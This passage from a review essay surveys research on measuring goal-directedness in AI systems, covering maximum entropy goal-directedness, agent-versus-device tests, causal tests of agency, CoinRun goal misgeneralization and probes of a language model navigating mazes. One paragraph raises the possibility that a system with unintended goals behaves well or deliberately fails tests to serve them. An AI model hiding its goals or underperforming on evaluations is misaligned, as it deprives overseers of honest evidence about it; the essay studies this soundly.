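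*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' view would make agency a feature of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But the entropy of argon depends on the chosen variables and still determines how much work an experimenter who controls them can extract. The paper proposes instead that only systems in the highest of three classes of information processing can be agents. This could be a good principle for choosing a frame, but a frame is still needed, because someone must decide where a system ends before classifying how it processes information.

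### Predicting a system in new conditions

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the system would do in every situation and doesn't know only its goal. In practice, people who test an AI system usually know what they trained it to achieve, but have seen how it behaves only in some conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what these testers can prove about its behaviour in other conditions. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose the action with the best expected result. It also assumes that the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions were correct in the conditions where people observed it.

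Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In a simplified world, blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Of every 100 patients, 40 are at level 1, and B would cure all of them while A would cure 20. Of the 60 at level 0, each treatment would cure 20. B therefore cures 60 patients in 100 and A cures 40, and the AI prefers B.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. For the 40 who would have been at level 1 anyway, nothing changes. For the other 60, the AI's choice depends on what it believes would happen to them at level 1, which none of the data show. It might believe that B would cure 40 of them and A none, which brings the totals to 80 cured with B and 20 with A. Or it might believe that B would cure none and A all 60, which brings the totals to 40 with B and 80 with A. Both beliefs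 fit all the observations, but they lead to opposite choices.

The data do set some limits. At level 1, B must cure at least the 40 patients it is known to cure and at most all 100, while A must cure between 20 and 80. So in the AI's view, B's advantage lies between −40 and +80 patients. To be sure that the AI won't choose A, an observer would need B's worst case to be better than A's best. This can happen if the new conditions resemble the old. For example, if 90 of the 100 patients had been at level 1 already, and B cured 80 of those and A cured 30, then B would cure at least 80 and A at most 40. Bellot and colleagues proved that whenever B's worst case is not better than A's best, some model that fits the data would lead the AI to choose A.

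If the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much data there is. Knowing how common each level is among the new patients helps a little. In an older population with 90 patients in 100 at level 1, Bellot and colleagues could show that B's advantage for patients at that level was at least −55 in 100, but they couldn't rule out +100.

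Weaker assumptions widen the range. In the example, if the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the observed frequencies, the range of −40 to +80 becomes −55 to +88. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that merely accompanies recovery. If it counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the range is −64 to +82. If nobody knows how its goal relates to recovery, its past behaviour does not narrow the range, which is then −100 to +100.

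Some of the AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour even in familiar conditions. One example is whether it thinks its decisions are fair, meaning that each patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing its decisions are fair, so behaviour can never show that it believes they are unfair. Behaviour can't show that it believes they are fair either.

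An observer can reasonably expect more than these limits allow them to prove. The belief that leads the AI to choose A implies that B cures everyone who is naturally at level 1 and nobody whom the drug has put there, while A cures everyone the drug has put there. A doctor would think this unlikely, and might doubt that a well-trained AI believes it. Bellot and colleagues show that causal assumptions can narrow the range. In their example, it is enough to assume that some measured factor accounts for any misleading correlation between blood pressure and recovery.

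## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Many goals fit the same behaviour, but an observer who has decided which goals to consider can measure how well each one predicts what a system does. Dennett held that a goal's predictive success is a matter of fact, though he did not propose a way to measure it. Researchers have since proposed several measures, which differ mainly in what they compare the goal with, such as a mechanical rule, random behaviour, or the best the system could have done.

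### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, while an *agent* picks whatever best serves some goal. Each explanation gives the observed behaviour a certain probability. If both start with a probability of 1/2, Bayes's theorem gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

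They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, simple rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps towards it. The calculation averages over rules, goals and error rates, so the observer doesn't have to guess them beforehand.

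When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. Even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds favoured an agent by about 98,000 to one, because that balloon was hard to reach.

The verdict can depend on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and turned towards another before reaching it. The odds favour an agent by hundreds of trillions to one if agents may change their goals, but favour a device by about a trillion to one if they must keep the same goal. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classed it as a device. An observer could describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but the test included only four goals, all of them balloons.

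Orseau and colleagues also described an ideal version that includes every device a program can describe and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs contain an interpreter that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore makes the description longer by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, no amount of behaviour can favour an agent by more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. The limit depends on the programming language. Penalising slow programs weakens the limit, but then almost anything may look like an agent, because the penalty applies to devices' computing time but not to agents' planning. One remedy they suggested was to double the penalty for complicated goals.

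The result is called a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. It meets the requirement that the lectern suggested, since it compares explaining the behaviour by a goal with explaining it by a simple rule. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

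### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and Simon McGregor have asked instead whether anyone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) summarises the method. An *interpretation map* assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over something the machine can only partly observe. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, that state's distribution must be the one Bayes's theorem gives.

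A simple example is a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one when a coin lands heads, and goes down by one when it lands tails. Suppose the coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and we interpret the number n as the belief that the odds in favour of 70% are (7/3)ⁿ to one. This interpretation is consistent, because each head should multiply those odds by 7/3 and each tail should divide them by 7/3, which is how the counter's moves change them. If the counter can't go above 2, the interpretation fails, because another head at 2 should raise the odds but leaves the counter unchanged.

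A machine can have more than one consistent interpretation. The same counter can be interpreted equally well as representing beliefs about a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with a count of n representing odds of 4ⁿ to one. Any machine also passes the consistency test if every state represents the same complete certainty about the coin, because no evidence can change such a belief.

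A later version of the method adds a goal and requires the machine's actions to maximise expected reward given the beliefs assigned to it. If our counter also bets on heads when it is above zero and on tails when it is below, we can interpret it as trying to guess the next toss correctly, but not as trying to guess wrong while holding the same beliefs. However, a reward that is always zero meets the requirement here too, because every action maximises it.

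McGregor and colleagues considered only behaviour, not internal states. They paired each environment with an event that counts as success, and called a policy optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. They proved that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some such pair. This applies to a rock as well as to a chess program. It is stronger than the earlier result that every policy maximises something, because the goal and the environment together determine the behaviour completely.

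A random policy can be uniquely optimal only if the observer limits which policies the system could have had. For example, a driver must take the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An observer who assumed he could count exits would think this policy a poor one.

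McGregor and colleagues say Orseau's test assumes that agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle, and they conclude that their work calls this assumption into question. But the test requires only two lists of explanations, not a natural boundary between agents and non-agents, and its result applies only to those lists.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

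In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The candidate goal is a utility function U that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

To test this goal, we need to know how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. It might not always succeed, because an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, following Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. For example, if the mouse's average score is 0.6, the model predicts that it finds the cheese 80% of the time on each side. A mouse could also average 0.6 by always finding the cheese on the left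 and finding it 60% of the time on the right, but nothing in the goal explains why it would do better on one side.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = e^(β E[U | d, s]) ÷ Σ e^(β E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the system observes, d is an action, and the sum covers all the available actions d′. E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action. The number β measures how reliably the system chooses better actions. The system chooses at random when β is 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best action as β grows. Such policies are called *softly optimal*. For several decisions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the last one, so that each choice takes later rewards into account.

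The score is then:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum covers the system's decisions D, and k is the number of options at each. E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm is higher when the goal predicts the decision better, and the second is the score of a random guess.

For the mouse, the best value of β is ln 2. This gives the two actions weights of 2 and 1/2, so the predicted probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

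MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, the total is about 3.9 nats (20 × 0.193). That record is about 47 times as probable under the softly optimal policy as under random movement.

A mouse that always goes left is also perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so its MEG for cheese is zero. The score counts only the part of its behaviour that the goal predicts.

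### Why avoiding the cheese scores as high

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, does not change a system's MEG. Multiplying the utilities can change the score from an older method, which keeps β at 1. With that method, the average logarithm for a mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13 if the utilities are 1 and −1, but −0.018 if they are 2 and −2. MEG allows β to adjust, so doubling the utilities only halves β.

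The proof works for any multiplier except zero, including negative ones. Multiplying by −1 turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, so both goals must give the same score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, with β at minus infinity. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and that a mouse that never touches cheese is not avoiding it by accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which is necessary for telling whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

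A second result is that MEG is zero for a random policy and can't exceed the sum of ln k over all the decisions, where k is the number of options in each. It reaches this maximum if the policy is the single best or the single worst one for the goal. Ten choices between two options allow a maximum of 6.9 nats, compared with 0.69 for one such choice, so a high total may just mean that the system made many decisions. The lectern has only one option, and ln 1 is zero, so its MEG is zero however well its supposed goal fits.

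MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does influences tomorrow's weather, every policy has the same expected utility for the goal of making it sunny. The most random policy is then the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

An observer who doesn't know which goal to test can score every utility function in a class and take the highest score. If utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. One can prove that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer may therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without having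 to wait.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but most of the top row between them is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They measured MEG for this reward and for the best-fitting utility function they could find with a small neural network.

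In the first experiment, the agent made a certain proportion of its moves at random and otherwise took the best action. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since the optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because a softly optimal agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its falls from the cliff lower its average reward, and MEG compares it with a softly optimal agent that has the same low average reward and behaves much more randomly. The score therefore depends on which mistakes the agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

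The second experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three or four. The agent followed the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score does rise slightly from three squares to four. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the reward it was optimizing.

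When the goal is a single square, the utility function found by the search scores lower than the true reward. If the network can represent that reward, the best utility function should score at least as high. The search can stop before finding the best one, so the score it reaches is guaranteed only to be a lower bound on the best score.

### What the measurer chooses

An observer who uses MEG must choose the decisions, the variables the goal may depend on, and the situations in which to watch the system. Abel and colleagues count maximum entropy among the extra principles that an observer adopts to exclude trivial goals.

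The choice of variables matters most. If the utility of the mouse that always goes left depends on its own movement instead of the cheese, "it wants to go left" predicts every decision, and the score rises from 0 to 0.69. In general, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A useful measurement would have to consider an effect of the text, such as whether a customer buys something after reading it.

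Leaving a variable out of the utility function can make the score too low. Suppose a robot fetches whichever of two tools its user names. If the utility depends only on which tool it fetches, the robot seems to choose at random. If the utility can also depend on the user's request, the robot gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, so the system may still be goal-directed.

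The score also depends on which situations come up. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of a grid and get very different scores. An observer cannot calculate MEG from recordings alone, because the calculation requires knowing how other policies would have done in the same environment.

MEG's comparison with random behaviour is a weaker test than Orseau's comparison with devices. A thermostat that always does the best thing for the room's temperature scores the maximum, even though a short rule predicts its behaviour just as well. A high MEG therefore shows that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, but not that the goal is needed to predict it.

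### The missing cheese and the second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern the mathematics of MEG. In one example, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it. The paper argues that walking about at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

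But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this situation, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours do score equally, but they all score zero. The reply would work against a measure that divided each score by the maximum, but MEG doesn't do that.

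They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt whether the zero result covers this case, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. The proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is zero here too. The score can be positive for a different goal, one whose utility also depends on something the mouse controls, such as how long it survives.

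The score can't separate wanting something from being able to get it. When there is no cheese, a mouse that wants it and a mouse that is indifferent to it both score zero.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. An observer can separate some of them by changing the corridor, such as by swapping the cheese for bread, but there are always more distinctions to test. The problem arises even when each goal is precisely defined, as in CliffWorld. When the true goal had four squares, it scored 18.9, while a narrower goal scored 35.4. Taking the highest score over many utility functions tends to favour narrow goals, and the narrowest goal is to do exactly what the system does.

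In the last example, two mice smell the same cheese, and each decides where to go while observing the other's decision. Each decision then depends on the other, and MEG's causal models don't allow such loops. Models from game theory can handle these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other may have to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

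Part of this difficulty comes from the example's setup. Mice that move at the same moment can't see each other's moves first, and if each reacts to the other's previous move, there is no loop. As long as the second mouse follows a fixed rule, one can then treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate MEG as before. If the second mouse changes its rule because of what it thinks the first is planning, the measurer has to model that reasoning as well, and the objection stands.

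Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. If they are right, no single score belongs to the mouse alone, but anyone who uses the same corridor, variables and utility function will still get 0.19 for the first mouse.

### Allowing for ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have an accurate sense of smell but not always follow it, or it may always follow a sense of smell that is right only 80% of the time. MEG can distinguish these mice if the causal model includes what they smell, and the second mouse then scores 0.69. If the model includes only where the cheese is, both score 0.19.

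Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built ability into the definition. For them, goal-directedness is the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each result is an average. The mouse with the good nose scores 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6, and the one with the poor nose scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. A mouse with a good nose that always avoids the cheese scores −1, so this measure, unlike MEG, can be negative. But it is undefined in the black hole example, where even a mouse that used all its abilities would do no better than a random one, so the formula divides zero by zero.

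They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

To find out how tall a tower a model could build, the researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over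 random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

In another task, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

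Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain.

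Ranking the models by score gave roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. For example, GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given pair of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to choose which towers to build, so its score was lower. The order was also similar, except among the Gemini models, in a separate test of how persistently the models rebuilt a fallen tower. This consistency suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks.

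A model might do worse on a long task simply because it has more text to keep track of. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the text was not the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

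Calling this a lack of motivation assumes that the models knew what to do. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. But deciding how many measurements are enough is also an ability, and the single-block task doesn't fully test it. A model that stops measuring too early may have misjudged how much an error would matter.

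The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing one of those goals very well. The result therefore depends on which goal the observer chooses, as it does with MEG.

The method depends most on models making a full effort in the simple tasks. If a model is as careless when measuring a single block as in a more complex task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. They would notice the mistake if the score were above 1, but could miss it otherwise. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The two best models already scored so close to the maximum that the same tasks would be of little use for comparing later models.

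*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a system with goals its developers didn't intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals. Its behaviour under test would then be poor evidence of its goals, even after accounting for its ability, so the paper proposes examining the system's internal representations as well.

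## Interventions and internal structure as evidence of a goal

A high score on a measure such as MEG shows that a goal describes a system's behaviour well. To test whether the goal belongs to the system itself, researchers can change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it acts differently. They can also look inside the system for a representation of the goal, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

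### Systems that would change their policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt to a wider one. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

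In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal graph is a chain:

choice → position → cheese

Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese therefore chooses right. The experimenter now changes the links in the chain, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

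- If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse switches to choosing left.
- If the ice makes the mouse go the wrong way 75% of the time, it also switches to left.
- If the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, changing the ice no longer affects its choice. Its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.
- If the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese no longer affects its choice. It was responding to the cheese only because its choice made a difference.

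These results identify the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its purpose. Kenton and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option. But like MEG, the method doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that avoids it, because both would switch sides.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They also count the process that trains a neural network as an agent, but usually not the trained network, whose policy no longer changes.

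A language model may be an exception, because someone can tell it in the prompt that "left" now means "right". Block's lookup table would also adapt if its programmers had included replies to such messages. Passing the test therefore doesn't show how a system works inside.

### What the experimenter still chooses

Kenton and colleagues call their classification frame-dependent because it depends on which variables are in the graph. Suppose an experimenter records only the mouse's choice and position. The mouse still switches sides when the ice changes, and nothing in the graph comes after its position, so an experimenter using the method will conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. An experimenter who also records the cheese will conclude that the mouse wants cheese.

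The number of agents can also depend on the choice of variables. Many reinforcement learning systems have a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which uses those estimates to choose actions. With variables for both parts, the method finds two agents: a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims at actions with high estimates. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

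However, only the experimenter who records where the cheese is can predict that the mouse will switch sides when the cheese moves. Once the two experimenters agree on the variables and how to change them, an experiment can settle whether the mouse switches.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Although a trained network's policy is fixed, researchers can test it in a situation where two possible goals call for different actions. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

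Going for the coin and going right therefore led to the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent still picked up many coins, because they were often in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't detect it, so saying that the agent ignores the coin slightly overstates the result.

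The agent's goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But its critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to that value. The actor had thus come to favour moving right, while the critic favoured being near the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

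A similar test separated colour from shape. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but scored points only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

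Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

Training on more varied levels makes agents more likely to learn the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

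The network in CoinRun did not change between training and testing. Even when it was collecting every coin at the end of the level, it would have run past a coin placed elsewhere, and this was a fact about the network before anyone thought of testing it. But "go right" is still not the only goal that fits, since an agent that wanted to get as far as possible from the start would also pass through the wall.

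### A language model in a maze

The CoinRun agent had to learn its goal from rewards, but a language model can be told what to do. In the 2026 conference paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose one move at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

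The model made the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. On open floors it never made a wrong move, but in the densest mazes a third of its moves were wrong. Mistakes in harder mazes are poor evidence that it had no goal, since it may have lacked the ability to solve them.

The researchers then rotated, reflected, or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that relied on a habit such as going right should have done much worse after some of them. The tests could have missed small effects, but this is good evidence against a simple directional habit like that of the CoinRun agent.

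Keys affected the model's behaviour. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. Of these, 75% went towards the key, though a random wrong move would sometimes do so too.

A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

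Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which described at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up a key before opening a door. Changing that wording would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, "it wants to reach the goal in as few steps as possible" predicts most of the model's moves but misses a regular exception.

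### What probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the maze inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict something from these activations. One probe used activations and the coordinates of a square to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Other probes predicted the distance to the goal and the model's next moves. The researchers compared activations from just before the model began to reason with activations from just after it finished.

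| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 42% correct | 66% correct |
| Next five moves | 7.3% all correct | less than 7.3% all correct |

The map was blurred, and the probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on the largest grids its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true goal. Random guessing would predict the next move correctly 25% of the time and all of the next five moves about 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues concluded that reasoning shifts what the activations encode away from the layout of the maze and towards the next move.

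The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given the blurred map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. But an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. Overall, 83% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 87% in the real maze, so the beliefs attributed to the model fitted its behaviour slightly worse than the real maze did. The researchers could reverse this result by allowing several possible locations for the agent and the goal, but that also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

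### The labels come from the researcher

The probe in these experiments could output only categories that the researchers had chosen, such as "goal" and "wall". Its success shows that the activations contain information about those categories, but the model may not use it. On 11 × 11 grids, a simple probe that could only add up weighted activations was right 39% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger one. The model may store its map in a form that the simple probe can't decode, or the larger probe may be working out part of the map itself.

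The problem is worse when the label is "goal-directed". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system must look far ahead to do well when rewards are rare, so they treated training with rare rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. To imitate rare rewards in a language model, they trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every *token* (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens chosen at random from each text.

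A classifier learned to tell these copies apart by their activations. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems. When trained only on the one-token and every-token copies, it placed the ten-token copies between them. Xu and Rivera called these results preliminary. The classifier had clearly detected some trace of how the copies were trained. But a model that gets feedback on one token also gets far less feedback in total, and it's not obvious that less feedback makes a model more goal-directed.

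Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers who use such probes choose examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the probe will generalise. Without an exact definition of goal-directedness, nobody can check whether it does. They add that systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so what a probe learns from one system may not apply to another.

To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify the task from a network's weights. The probes did no better than chance. This counts against reading goals directly from weights, but Xu and Rivera used activations. Anyone could still tell which task a network had learned by running it on a few examples, so the probes' failure doesn't show that there was nothing to find.

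Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse may reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow. Examining its brain might reveal that it searches for yellow, but predicting that it will find cheese also requires knowing what is yellow in its surroundings. The agent that chose the yellow gem shows how this can matter in practice, because colour had led it to the right object throughout training.

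### Changing the representation

Altering the representation that the probe found can answer part of this objection. If the representation is correctly labeled a "goal", changing the location it encodes should make the system head for the new location.

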